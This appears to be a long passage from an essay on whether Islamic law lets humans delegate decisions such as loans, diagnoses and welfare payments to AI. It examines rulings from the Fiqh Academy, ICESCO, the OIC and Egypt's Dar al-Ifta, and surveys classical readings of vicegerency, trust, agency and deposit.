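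Al-Ghazal expects AI in medicine to improve diagnosis, fit treatment to the individual patient and make hospitals more efficient. He wants people to review end-of-life decisions, so the system would only advise on those. A hospital can rebook a patient whom its scheduling software sent to the wrong clinic, but it cannot correct a mistaken decision to switch off a ventilator.

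## What Islamic juristic and intergovernmental bodies have adopted

The scholars who permit lending software or diagnostic systems give individual opinions. In May 2025, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Council of jurists adopted a collective position on AI in Doha. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes AI permissible by default.

The resolution is less than a page long. The Council describes AI as technology that simulates human intelligence, with many benefits and some potential harms. It then permits people to develop and use AI on six conditions:

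1. Its purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

None of these conditions requires a human to decide anything. The words amanah, khilafah and maqasid do not appear in the resolution. A bank could let software refuse loans and still meet all six conditions if its contracts were lawful, its records were secure and it could show how the software reached its results. A bank that reads applicants' social media posts would have trouble meeting the fourth condition, and one that cannot explain its refusals would have trouble meeting the sixth. Having an officer sign each refusal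 would not fix either problem.

Someone who wants to require a human decision could still try to read that requirement into the second condition. Rehman and Khalid might argue that replacing a person's conscience with a program is itself a harm, however good the results. The Council does not say which harms count or how to weigh them against benefits, so the condition does not settle that argument.

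### The presumption of permissibility

The Council gives no reasons for its starting point, but Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, gives some in a fatwa that the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, issued in September 2025. The fatwa, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, on asking AI applications for religious rulings, cites Qur'an 45:13, where God puts everything in the heavens and the earth at humankind's service. It also cites a hadith in which Muhammad says that what God has allowed is lawful, what he has forbidden is unlawful, and what he has left unmentioned is a pardon that people should accept.

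Jurists call this presumption of permissibility *ibahah*. Kasule's term for having creation at one's service, *taskhir*, comes from a verb in the verse. Kasule concluded from taskhir that people must stay in control of AI, while the Mufti concludes from the same idea that they may use it.

The presumption covers AI in general but does not make every use permissible. The Mufti adds a rule from Ibn Abd al-Salam that a means takes the same ruling as the end it serves. Face-matching software is therefore forbidden to a blackmailer and may be a duty for a police force that has no other way to find a missing child.

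At the Doha session, the Council also adopted a resolution on *istishab*, the presumption that an earlier ruling continues until evidence changes it. Jurists often treat the presumption of permissibility as one form of istishab. Under the resolution, as printed in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Academy News* (2025), a jurist who doubts whether a ruling exists should presume that it does not. The jurist must first search thoroughly for contrary evidence and must respect the aims of the law.

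Anyone who would forbid a hospital to let software read its scans therefore bears the burden of proof. AbuTaleb and colleagues try to meet that burden for fatwas by requiring an accountable author. Writers who rely on Qur'an 33:72 could cite the verse as evidence, and the presumption does not refute them, but they would still have to show why accepting the trust creates a duty to decide in person.

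### What the same Council did elsewhere

Trust and vicegerency may be absent because resolutions are short and practical, and jurists leave the theology to their research papers. This probably explains the missing verses, but it explains the missing aims of the law less well, because the Council used those aims freely in the same week. It permitted digital games as long as they do not harm religion, life, intellect, property or offspring. In a resolution on donated breast milk for premature babies, it told authorities to legislate in line with the aims of preserving life and lineage.

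The Council has also reserved some decisions for particular people. Under the Academy's resolution on mental illness, qualified psychiatrists and similar professionals assess how far an illness affects a person's understanding, and the courts determine whether that person has lost legal capacity. Only someone qualified for ijtihad may apply istishab. The jurists were not thinking about software when they wrote these rules, and a judge could perhaps consult a program without breaking them. Still, Resolution 258 could easily have included a sentence reserving some medical or judicial decisions for humans.

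The Council openly postponed its rulings on eating insects and on stunning birds before slaughter, saying that it needed more research, but it did not do the same for the question of who should decide a loan. On AI, it recommended symposiums and a study of whether the law could grant AI legal personality, meaning the standing to hold rights and duties of its own. That study might touch on the loan question, but the Council did not ask for an answer to it.

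### The Riyadh Charter

The Council reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World before it adopted the resolution. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO) launched the Charter with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority in September 2024. ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024) describes the Charter's purpose as providing a global framework for developing AI in line with the values and ethics of the Islamic world.

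ICESCO explained the contents to education ministers a few weeks later in Muscat. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) divides the principles into four groups:

- *Overarching principles* include relevance, resilience and precaution.
- *Principles for design* concern dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity.
- *Principles for conduct* name virtues that developers and users should have, such as wisdom, responsibility and competence.
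- *Principles for governance* cover "human control over AI systems", accountability for their impacts, and redress and compensation for harm.

The last group comes closest to what the scholars ask for. But a hospital can control a system without deciding each case, by testing it, supervising it and switching it off when it fails. Ibrahim would accept that arrangement, but Rehman and Khalid would not, and ICESCO's wording fits either position. Compensation resembles *daman*, or liability without sin, and a hospital can also owe it when its doctors never saw the scan.

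The virtues in the third group more closely resemble the views of Taha and of Rehman and Khalid, who also want the people behind the machine to be good, but ICESCO does not connect these virtues to the trust. Its English document for the ministers refers to Islamic values and to Islam as a moral compass, but does not use the terms amanah, khilafah or maqasid. The Arabic version, *ميثاق الذكاء الاصطناعي للعالم الإسلامي* (2024), uses the word maqasid in its everyday sense, in a sentence about developing AI with ethical and responsible intentions.

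ICESCO justified a new charter partly by complaining that existing ones ignore local cultures, but its drafters also drew on those charters, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Commission's guidelines. Human control and accountability are common principles in such texts, and a reader could accept ICESCO's version of them without knowing anything about Islam.

The Charter has a narrower subject than most of the scholars' work. ICESCO works on education, science and culture, and it intended the Charter to address when people may ethically use AI to produce, transmit and share knowledge. That includes a school that lets software mark examinations but not a bank that lets software refuse loans, although ICESCO's summary of the preamble also mentions health care.

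### From approval to implementation

In March 2025, the 53 member states on ICESCO's Executive Council unanimously approved the Riyadh Charter for AI at a meeting in Tunisia. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that they affirmed their commitment to stronger AI governance and responsible adoption. Approval on those terms does not require any ministry to appoint a responsible person. ICESCO describes the Charter as "pedagogical and awareness-raising" and denies any attempt to restrict academic, industrial or commercial freedom.

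Two months later, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, presented the Charter to the Fiqh Academy in Doha. AlMalik is a member of the Academy and chaired the committee that drafted the AI session's decisions. ICESCO (2025) reports that senior scholars praised the Charter and that some called for the Council to include it in its final recommendations. The Charter appears in Resolution 258 only in the list of documents the Council had reviewed.

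ICESCO and the Saudi authority reprinted the Riyadh Charter in an academic journal in 2026. The abstract of *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) mentions wide endorsement by Islamic scholars and policymakers, and adds that speakers at the Doha session called the Charter a moral and strategic compass. AlMalik used much the same words in his own address there. The resolution, however, contains no endorsement that a jurist could cite.

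In December 2025, AlMalik and the head of the Saudi authority signed an agreement to implement the Charter. According to ICESCO (2025), the agreement provides for joint initiatives, better AI skills in member states and safe use of the technology. The initiatives are to follow seven principles, including "accountability and responsibility" and "humanity". Only the two organizations signed, so no government took on a new duty, and the announcement gives no deadline or penalty. One later product is an Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Index, which ICESCO launched in Baku, according to Leaders MENA. An index can embarrass a government that has no rules on automated decisions, and this may be the strongest pressure available to ICESCO, which cannot legislate.

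### The Jeddah Declaration

The OIC's human rights commission (OIC-IPHRC) did invoke vicegerency in its *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), which it adopted in July 2024, two months before the launch in Riyadh. The first paragraph describes free will and intelligence as gifts from God to humankind as his "Viceregent" on earth, and treats them as key principles for regulating AI.

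The Commission does not use that sentence to argue that people should make certain decisions themselves. One could argue that if God gave people free will so that they could promote virtue and prevent vice, perhaps they should exercise it when they sentence a defendant or refuse a patient treatment. But the Commission does not mention vicegerency again in the following 32 paragraphs, and it does not mention amanah or maqasid at all. It bases most of its recommendations on international human rights law, the United Nations Charter and the OIC's own charter.

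Several paragraphs do concern accountability:

- Automated decision-making can blur the accountability of public officials.
- AI could escape human leadership, effective regulation and legal accountability.
- States should provide remedies, in and out of court, for people whom AI has harmed.
- States should consider independent bodies with the authority to audit AI systems, hold organizations to account and give victims redress.
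- Developers should look for human rights risks in their systems and set up ways for people to complain.

The first of these is the most useful for the argument about delegation. If a welfare office stops a family's payments because of a score, the family may find nobody who accepts responsibility, since the official blames the software and the supplier blames the official. The Commission's remedy is oversight, audit and redress. A government could adopt all three and still let software stop payments, as long as somebody had to answer for the result and the family could appeal.

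The Commission comes closer to objecting to machine decisions when it discusses medicine. It worries that AI systems that prescribe drugs may weaken the ability of families and national authorities to prevent illegal practices. This concern is about who controls health care, and it would apply equally to a human doctor prescribing from abroad.

The Commission also urged the Fiqh Academy to lead a study of AI in Islamic jurisprudence. Ten months later, in Resolution 258, the Academy answered the most general question, whether AI is lawful. It did not address the Commission's remark about vicegerency or its worry about officials.

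### Fatwas

Official bodies are much firmer about religious rulings. In the fatwa from Dar al-Ifta, the Grand Mufti tells a man who often puts religious questions to AI applications that he may not rely on them for a fatwa. The Mufti accepts that some applications match human experts at certain tasks, but says that no program so far has the flexibility of a person who commands all the tools of ifta' and can adjust an answer to the time, the place and the questioner's circumstances.

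Other Egyptian officials have since taken similar positions. Mustafa Abdel Karim, a member of the Mufti's senior advisory committee, said on television in July 2026 that ChatGPT is a research aid and cannot replace scholars. In Veto's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026), he objects that specialists have not fully checked the data behind such models, and compares asking them for a ruling to seeking treatment from someone who is not a doctor. The same month, Shorouk's *أمين عام الفتوى* (2026) reported a fatwa official's view that people may not rely on AI *independently* to interpret the Qur'an, which leaves room for using it under a scholar's guidance. Shorouk's *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs said AI tools are neither an approved religious reference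 nor a standard for judging what Islamic law requires.

These officials reach nearly the same conclusion as AbuTaleb and colleagues, but the Mufti's short answer and Abdel Karim's remarks rest on competence. The qualifier "so far" limits the objection to current models. If a model one day knew the texts as well as a mufti and fitted its answers to the questioner as carefully, the Mufti would have to give another reason, most obviously that an answer needs an accountable author. The comparison with doctors has a similar weakness, because it supports trusting whoever has the expertise, and in Microsoft's simulated cases the system diagnosed far better than the physicians did.

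### Who has to follow these texts

| Text | What it asks for | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 258 | Six conditions on purpose, effects and conduct | States only if they enact it; Islamic banks if their religious boards follow the Academy |
| Riyadh Charter | Human control, accountability and compensation, in ICESCO's summary | No company or court directly; 53 states have approved it |
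| December 2025 agreement | Joint initiatives, training and safe use | ICESCO and the Saudi authority |
| Jeddah Declaration | Audits, oversight and remedies | Nobody; it makes recommendations to states, developers and the United Nations |
| The Grand Mufti's fatwa | No reliance on AI for fatwas | Believers who accept the Mufti's answer |

In a resolution on Islamic finance from the same session, the Academy itself calls its resolutions a supreme reference on Islamic law for OIC states and for Muslim communities everywhere, and says the religious boards of Islamic banks must ensure compliance with them. It cannot enforce this, but many boards take its rulings seriously, so Resolution 258 will probably matter most in Islamic banks. A board that applied it to lending software would ask about privacy, documentation and lawful contracts, and could approve the software without requiring a loan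 officer to read the applications.

In practice, that result conflicts with the position of the strictest scholars, though the Academy has not rejected their argument. Rehman and Khalid would forbid what the board could approve. Ibrahim, Kannike and Fahm, and Zulkepli and colleagues could accept the board's decision because they ask for supervision and clear responsibility. Raquib and colleagues could accept it if the software did no more damage than the officers.

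The gap is partly due to genre, because delegates from dozens of states can agree on accountability more easily than on what Adam accepted in Qur'an 33:72. A council can still reserve a decision for a person, as the Academy did for judges and the Mufti did for scholars. The official bodies have neither endorsed nor ruled out a duty to decide personally on loans, diagnoses and welfare payments. The study of legal personality may not settle this question, since the Academy could deny that a machine can ever be a legal person and still let a bank act on the machine's output.

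## Whether the Qur'an makes humans God's vicegerents

Muslim scholars have disputed the meaning of Qur'an 2:30 for more than a thousand years, and some think it is wrong to say that God has a vicegerent at all. The OIC's human rights commission called humankind God's "Viceregent" on earth without defending the title, and Kasule and the Razzaqs cite the verse as if everyone agreed on its meaning.

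The Arabic root of *khalifa* has to do with coming after someone or taking their place. The singular noun occurs only twice in the Qur'an, in God's announcement to the angels (2:30) and in his command to David (38:26). Shavarani points out in *Überprüfung der Lehre des Gottes Kalifen in Anbetracht des Umweltschutzes* that the phrase "God's khalifa on earth" does not occur in the Qur'an. Readers of 2:30 therefore have to infer whose place the khalifa takes.

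### Successors, generations and judges

Al-Tabari, who died in 923, collected three main answers from earlier authorities:

- *The khalifa succeeds earlier creatures.* In a report from Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas, the jinn, invisible beings whom God made from fire, lived on earth first and shed blood there until angels drove them out. Adam took their place. This would explain why the angels expected bloodshed.
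- *Human generations succeed one another.* Al-Hasan al-Basri, a preacher who died in 728, thought God meant Adam's descendants, each generation replacing the last.
- *The khalifa judges on God's behalf.* A report traced to Muhammad's companion Ibn Mas'ud gives this role to Adam and to those who, like him, obey God and judge justly. The people who shed blood are not God's khalifas.

According to Liew, in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah*, Wadad al-Qadi found in 1988 that the earliest commentators generally took the khalifa to be Adam and humankind, who had replaced the jinn or the angels. They made little effort to connect the verse with the caliphs of their own day, although doing so would have flattered those in power.

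Later commentators did connect the Qur'anic khalifa with the political office of caliph. Liew finds that from the twelfth century several commentators, including al-Baghawi and al-Razi, described Adam as God's deputy, who carries out God's rulings, commands and punishments. Theologians and jurists defined the caliph's duties in much the same terms. Al-Razi supported this reading with 38:26, where God makes David a khalifa and tells him to judge. Al-Qurtubi went further and treated 2:30 as the basis for appointing a caliph. Ibn Kathir copied part of al-Qurtubi's legal discussion, though he leaned towards reading khalifa as generations that succeed one another.

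The idea of judging on God's behalf is older than this change in vocabulary. *He Is The Khalifah Of Allah*, a Shi'i polemic, quotes many Sunni commentaries, including one by al-Mawardi. Al-Mawardi, who died in 1058, had already reported Ibn Mas'ud's view. Ibn al-Jawzi attributed the same view to Mujahid, whom al-Qadi counts among those who spoke of succession.

But most of these commentators did not give the office to everyone. Al-Baydawi (d. 1286) wrote that Adam and all the prophets were God's khalifas. The position in the Shi'i polemic is stricter: only those whom God appoints by revelation hold the office, and any other claimant is an impostor. Neither view makes a radiologist or a loan officer God's vicegerent.

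### Whether God can have a deputy

Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, objected to the idea that humans are God's vicegerents. He argued that a person needs a khalifa when he dies or goes away, but God is always alive and present. He pointed to a prayer in which travellers ask God to be the khalifa over the families they leave behind. In this prayer, God stands in for the traveller because the traveller is absent.

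A Saudi fatwa committee gives the same reason in IslamQA's *No one is described as the khaleefah of Allaah*. It compares 2:30 with 7:129, where Moses tells the Israelites that God may destroy their enemy and make them successors in the land, to see how they will act. They would be replacing Pharaoh's people, not God. IslamQA adds that when a man addressed Abu Bakr, the first caliph, as God's khalifa, he answered that he was Muhammad's khalifa and was content with that. Al-Mawardi reported that most scholars forbade the title "God's khalifa" for a ruler. This prohibition does not settle whether Adam was God's deputy, and al-Mawardi listed that among the possible readings of 2:30.

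Al-Baydawi had already answered the objection from absence. He wrote that God does not need a deputy but people do, because they cannot receive God's commands directly. This answer works well for prophets, who bring other people a message, but less well for humankind as a whole, because if everyone is a deputy, no one is left who needs one.

The doctoral thesis *The Multiplicity of Caliphs and the Unity of the Ummah* disputes another of Ibn Taymiyya's claims, that the word *khalifa* covers anyone who comes after someone else, appointed or not. It replies that God himself appoints the successors in the verses Ibn Taymiyya cites. That is true, but it does not make them God's deputies, because God can appoint people to succeed other people.

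Jaafar Sheikh Idris, a Sudanese scholar, took up the question in 1990 because of its political consequences. According to Islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, he argued that in the Qur'an khalifa often simply means a successor, and sovereignty belongs to God alone. He saw people as servants and trustees who cannot change the terms of their trust. He therefore rejected the claim that humans hold delegated sovereignty, but still considered them accountable.

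Sarra Tlili argues in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012) that ranking humans above the rest of nature conflicts with God's oneness and justice. In *An Excerpt from Animals in the Qur'an* (2015), she mentions an English translation that renders khalifa as "a temporary God". She says many Muslims would dislike this wording but not the role it implies, in which humans act for God among his creatures. She thinks a just God would not favour one species for its own sake. On her reading of the Qur'an, any being that worships and obeys God can please him, so creatures earn their status.

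Her objection weakens Kasule's argument for human control, because the five attributes he bases it on belong to humans as a species. Kasule could reply that a higher rank brings heavier duties. But if the duties come from God's commands, they would apply even without the rank.

### The defence of vicegerency

The fullest recent defence of the vicegerent reading is Lazhar's *Vicegerency in Islamic Thought and Scripture* (2023), whose main arguments are set out in a review by Mehdi Berriah. Lazhar argues that God would hardly have announced to the angels that humans would reproduce and succeed one another, since animals had done so long before Adam. God then shows the angels that Adam knows the names of all things and they do not, which Lazhar takes as proof that humans are fit for a task. He also cites sayings attributed to Muhammad and the early Muslims to answer the charge that modern reformers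 invented the idea.

Lazhar defines the vicegerent's task as acting on God's behalf to preserve the balance God established in the soul, society and nature, and to repair it where it fails. Aryan and Mostashreq (2025) also defend vicegerency in *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God*. They argue that Qur'an 2:30 is general enough to cover humanity in general, and that a successor must share attributes with the one he succeeds.

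The scene with the names is Lazhar's best evidence, because God would have no need to prove Adam's ability if Adam were only the next inhabitant. The argument about the announcement is weaker, because the angels ask about bloodshed, and a creature that might repeat the crimes of the jinn would be worth announcing even if it held no office. The names are also an awkward basis for excluding machines, since a language model can name things in dozens of languages. Lazhar could answer that he regards vicegerency as an ethical mission, but then moral responsibility, rather than the ability to name things, qualifies humans for it, and jurists already explain that responsibility through *taklif*.

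Ghaffar (2026), in *History and political Theology*, compares the Qur'anic term khalifa with ideas of vicarious kingship in Syriac Christianity. He finds that the Qur'an rejects the idea that one group of believers replaces another. In his view, the term mainly expresses the political nature of humans, each of whom is continuously accountable to the Creator.

The reading someone chooses determines how much 2:30 can contribute to a case for human decisions:

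| What khalifa means | Who holds the role | Support for human decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Successor to the jinn or angels | Adam and his descendants | None directly |
| Generations succeeding one another | Everyone in turn | None directly |
| Judge on God's behalf | Adam, the prophets and perhaps just rulers | Some for courts and governments, little for banks or hospitals |
| God's deputy | Every human being | The most, but only if a deputy may not delegate |

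Scholars have made serious arguments for the last two readings, but the wording of the verse does not require either. Any argument that depends on every human being God's deputy relies on the reading with the least support in the classical commentaries.

### How the idea became central

According to Lazhar, medieval scholars mostly used the word *khilafa* for the political institution. A few, such as al-Raghib al-Isfahani and the mystic Ibn Arabi, paid attention to vicegerency as the purpose of human life. Tlili writes that "God's vicegerent" became the dominant understanding of *khalifa* only in the last 150 years.

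Andrew March traces the political side of this change in *The Caliphate of Man* (2019), which he discusses in a forum with Anjum and other scholars. The reformers he studies had to reconcile God's sovereignty with government by the people. Rashid Rida (d. 1935) still hoped for a properly elected caliph. The South Asian thinker Abul A'la Mawdudi (d. 1979) held that only God is sovereign and traced the world's evils to people dominating one another. The Tunisian politician Rachid al-Ghannouchi (b. 1941) concluded that the whole Muslim community is God's khalifa, and that it works out the details revelation leaves open and supervises the state. March explains that, in this view, God has appointed no king, priest or scholar to stand between himself and the people.

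According to Islam.wiki, Mawdudi and the Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb read twentieth-century ideas about the state into the Qur'anic word khalifa. As Ovamir Anjum summarizes him in the forum, March himself holds that the reformers invented the caliphate of man.

Lazhar, who denies that the idea is modern, and March are both partly right. Al-Baghawi wrote in the twelfth century that the correct opinion was that Adam was God's khalifa, so the reformers did not invent the idea of a human deputy. But they extended the office to everybody and built a theory of government on it. Ghannouchi also drew on Ibn Taymiyya's argument that a caliph needs the allegiance of the people at large, although Ibn Taymiyya denied that God could have a khalifa.

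The reformers wanted to protect people from despots, and their version of vicegerency applies better to public institutions than to individual decisions. Suppose a ministry buys a scoring system to decide who receives welfare payments, and the supplier keeps the method secret. If not even a king may stand between God and the people, neither may the supplier, so someone who follows Ghannouchi could demand that citizens be able to inspect, change and remove the system. But they could also vote to keep it, and then no official would have to decide each family's case.

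### What humankind accepted

Qur'an 33:72, the verse on the trust, does not depend on the word khalifa, but some writers merge the trust with vicegerency. *Human Succession in Islam and civilization transformations* identifies the great trust with being God's successor. *Allah has caliphs*, a devotional text, quotes Imam-i Rabbani, an Indian Sufi who died in 1624, as saying that whoever is unworthy of being a caliph cannot bear the trust. Merging the two ideas weakens the argument from amanah, because anyone who doubts the vicegerent reading of 2:30 then has a reason to doubt the argument from 33:72 as well.

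The early authorities whom Ibn Kathir quotes mostly explain the trust as something God requires:

- *Obligation.* Ibn Abbas and several others said that the trust means religious duties. Zayd ibn Aslam named three of them: prayer, fasting and washing after sexual impurity.
- *Obedience.* In another report from Ibn Abbas, the trust is obedience.
- *Religion as a whole.* Qatada included duties and the limits that God has set.

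Abu Bakar and colleagues find a different approach in al-Qurtubi, for whom the trust also includes reason and freedom of choice. This matters for delegation because a person can often use a tool to carry out a duty, such as a calculator to work out the alms tax, but nobody can hand over reason or free choice in the same way. If the trust is a human capacity, a machine cannot take it from people, though they can neglect it. A loan officer whose bank installs lending software, for example, still has her reason and free choice but may get out of the habit of using them.

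God ends verse 33:72 by calling humankind unjust and ignorant. One early explanation in Ibn Kathir is that the human who took on the trust was heedless of God's command. In a report from Ibn Abbas, Adam sinned between the afternoon and nightfall of the day he accepted the trust. In the next verse, God says that he will punish hypocrites and idolaters and turn in mercy to believers, so a reader could apply the harsh words only to people who betray the trust.

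God does not praise human judgement on either interpretation, but he does not take back the trust. People are responsible even for things they often do badly. A hospital therefore cannot use this verse to justify preferring a doctor's diagnosis to that of more accurate software. If anything, its doctors have reason to welcome a second opinion, and its patients should be able to challenge a decision.

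The verse is not a reason to prefer the software either, because unjust and ignorant people also build it and choose its data. The verse best supports some check on whoever decides, or on whatever decides for them.

### Vicegerency as a reason to build AI

Writers who want to restrain AI often cite vicegerency, but it can also be a reason to develop the technology. Al-Baydawi listed *'imarat al-ard*, building up or cultivating the earth, among the tasks for which God appointed his khalifas. The modern commentator al-Zuhayli describes the khalifa as someone who cultivates and inhabits the earth and carries out God's rulings there. Lazhar reports that most modern intellectuals understand vicegerency mainly as building, settling and using the earth. Kasule's fourth attribute, *isti'mar*, comes from the same root as *'imarat*. The prophet Salih uses the verb form of *isti'mar* in Qur'an 11:61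 when he reminds his people, Thamud, that God settled them on the earth.

Suppose engineers in a dry region train a program to open and close irrigation gates based on the weather and the state of the crops. The farmers grow more food with less water, so on this understanding the engineers are doing what God put them on earth to do. The program also decides whose field gets water while everyone is asleep. Someone who treats cultivation as a sacred task has a reason to allow that if the water is shared fairly.

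Lazhar rejects this understanding of vicegerency. He argues that a deputy does what the principal would otherwise do, and God does not live off the earth's resources. He adds that God says in 51:56 that he created jinn and humans to worship him, so construction cannot be their main purpose. By Lazhar's definition, the irrigation program would serve vicegerency only if it helped to preserve the balance in society and nature. It would not meet that condition if it drained the river or ruined the farmers downstream, even if it produced a larger harvest.

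Other writers share Taha's worry about using up the earth. Murad (2015), in *Vicegerency and Nature*, links vicegerency to stewardship, an idea that Muslim environmentalists often invoke. Afif and Setiawan, in *Eco-Relational Khalifah*, criticize modern commentaries for presenting humans as rulers over other creatures, much as Taha criticizes mastery.

*Taskhir*, the idea that creation serves people, is a weak basis for Kasule's demand for human control. In Qur'an 14:33, God says that he has made the sun and moon serve people, but people control neither, so something can serve people without being under their command. Taskhir gives people a reason to be grateful for a useful machine, but they need a separate reason to supervise it closely.

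### The argument without vicegerency

An author who accepts Ibn Taymiyya's objection can still make most of the argument for human responsibility. The Ash'ari jurists based taklif on God's commands to people who can understand them, which does not require anyone to be God's deputy. Scholars who read khalifa as "successor" also still hold humans accountable. In 7:129, God watches how the successors act, and in 6:165 he tests people in what he has given them. Razzaq and Razzaq, who cite 6:165 for vicegerency, could cite it for accountability instead without weakening their argument much.

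Kasule would lose more, because his argument from rank depends on God having appointed humans and not machines. Taklif does not apply only to humans, since Muslims traditionally believe that God's commands also bind the jinn. To exclude machines, a defender of taklif could say that they lack comprehension, as the Ash'aris said of animals and objects, but this reason becomes less secure as AI improves. The defender could also say that revelation addresses humans and jinn but never machines, an argument that would hold whatever machines can do. But that shows only that a machine owes God no obedience, not whether a hospital may let it rank patients.

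Taklif is a burden, not a grant of power, as the slave in the hadith of the shepherds shows. Similarly, God may question a bank's directors about a loan that their software refused, but this does not mean they had to make the decision themselves.

A deputy's authority to act does not fill this gap, because a governor whom a king appoints can employ clerks and adopt procedures unless the king tells him to do a particular task in person. Even if every human being were God's vicegerent, someone who wanted to forbid automated lending would still need evidence that God had reserved lending decisions for humans. Dropping vicegerency therefore weakens the case for human authority less than it might seem.

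The Qur'an is more specific about judges. In 38:26 God commands David to judge between people with truth, and in 4:58 he commands those who judge to do so justly. Both commands apply whether David was God's deputy or the successor of earlier kings. A judge who signs whatever sentence a program produces, without reading the case, has arguably disobeyed them, but the Qur'an contains no comparable command for bankers to assess every loan.

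## Whether being accountable requires making the decision oneself

Nearly everyone who writes about amanah and AI agrees that a bank's directors remain accountable when their software refuses a loan. Many also conclude that the directors should never have let software decide, but that is a separate claim, because someone can believe that people always remain accountable and still let a machine decide.

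*AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024), a report from WISH, a health-policy forum in Qatar, connects the amanah of the medical profession with doctors' accountability both to God, who created the body, and to courts and professional bodies. Mainstream scholars hold that only humans, jinn and angels can be mukallaf, or bound by God's commands, which excludes animals and objects even when they behave somewhat rationally. Al-Zarkashi thought that the mental capacity required for taklif, the state of being bound in this way, is given by God rather than acquired as a skill. If he was right, a diagnostic program does not become mukallaf by learning to diagnose better.

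WISH points out that biased data can introduce errors into a diagnostic program before any doctor uses it, and sees a case for holding responsible the institution that chose, validated and deployed the program. A hospital's board could therefore be responsible for a misread scan that none of its members saw. WISH does not conclude that a doctor must make every diagnosis.

Accountability rules out delegation only if whoever answers for a decision must have made it. This is not a general rule in Islamic law. A custodian pays for the window that a child breaks, and the ruler in the hadith of the shepherds answers for people he has never met. The requirement might still hold for some decisions, but its defenders have to say which ones and why.

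Classical jurists faced a similar problem when they asked which tasks a person may delegate to someone else. The AI ethicists discussed so far make almost no use of the jurists' answers. The next few paragraphs apply those answers to software, so they extrapolate from classical law and do not describe a position these ethicists hold.

### Tasks that another person may do

Al-Qarafi sorted acts by whether their benefit depends on who performs them. Paying a debt does the same good whether the debtor or his cousin carries the money to the creditor, so the cousin may do it. Prayer benefits the worshipper because he humbles himself before God, so nobody can pray in his place. Al-Qarafi counted returning a deposit among the acts that another person may perform. In Qur'an 4:58, God commands people to return trusts, so a person can fulfil even the plainest duty of amanah through somebody else.

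Most diagnoses are like the repayment of a debt, in that the benefit doesn't depend on who provides it. A patient with a tumour benefits equally whether a doctor or software finds it. An apology is different, because a hospital that has injured a patient does little good by having software write to her. A decision to withdraw life support may be closer to an apology, since the family may need to know that the person who made it thought about his or her duty to the patient.

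Rehman and Khalid could reply that every consequential decision resembles prayer because it exercises the conscience of the person who makes it. But if the directors had to exercise their own consciences on every loan, they could not leave loans to an employee either. If the employee's conscience is enough, it is unclear why the consciences of the people who set the lending criteria and check the results are not. Rehman and Khalid's best answer is probably that nobody can foresee every applicant when setting criteria. That is a good reason to let applicants appeal to a person, but it does not require a person to decide the routine cases.

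### Agents and keepers

In a contract of agency, or *wakala*, a principal appoints an agent to buy, sell or do some other task. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist of the Shafi'i school, wrote that an agent who can do the task himself may not appoint someone else without the principal's permission. This rule makes sense because the principal trusted this particular agent and may not trust a stranger. Al-Nawawi allowed the agent to appoint someone else if he lacks the skill or the task does not suit someone of his position, and to hand over any work beyond what he can manage. The Hanafi school also lets an agent appoint another if the principal told him to use his own judgement.

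By analogy, a radiologist would need permission to leave scans to software if she had time to read them herself, but not if she had no time. Patients could give that permission. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ghaly, 2024) approaches medical accountability through the roles of three parties, whom WISH identifies as God, the patient and the physician. God owns the body, and the patient holds it in trust with authority to make decisions about it. A patient who agrees to an automated reading is using that authority, but harming a body is a sin even if the person consents. A hospital therefore could not use a consent form to justify a program it knew to be dangerous.

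Al-Nawawi's rule about permission could also support a general ban on delegation. If humankind holds the trust of Qur'an 33:72 as God's agent, then under this rule people may not hand decisions to machines, because God has not said that they may. This would reverse the burden of proof, since the presumption of permissibility lets people do whatever God has not forbidden.

The comparison with an agent has weaknesses. A principal picks one agent from many candidates, whereas humankind took on the trust as a whole, and people have always divided its tasks among themselves. Al-Nawawi's exceptions would also allow delegation wherever people lack the skill or have too much work.

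Software does not qualify as another agent either. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026) quote a standard in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption* that requires an agent to have legal capacity. The standard comes from AAOIFI, which sets accounting and religious standards for Islamic finance. Software has no legal capacity, so a bank that invests through it is using a tool rather than appointing someone. The reason behind al-Nawawi's rule may still apply. A client who chose the bank for its experienced fund manager could feel misled if a program picked her investments, so the bank should tell her that it uses one.

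Deposit, or *wadi'a*, is closer to the everyday meaning of amanah. The keeper is liable only for transgression or neglect. If he locks up a neighbour's jewellery properly and a thief breaks in, he owes nothing. If he lends it to a friend for a wedding, or leaves it on the doorstep, he must pay if it is lost. Al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi jurist, allowed the keeper to leave a deposit with members of his household. Giving it to an outsider made him liable, except in an emergency such as a house fire. Al-Nawawi let the keeper have someone help carry the deposit to a storeroom, as long as the keeper retained control of it.

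By al-Nawawi's standard, a hospital that tests its software, tracks its mistakes and can switch it off has kept control, even if no doctor reads every scan. A hospital that sends scans to a supplier whose program it can neither inspect nor stop is more like the keeper who hands the jewellery to a stranger. But a hospital can neglect its patients even when a doctor is in charge, for example by giving her more scans than she can read properly.

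### Ministers who judge and ministers who execute

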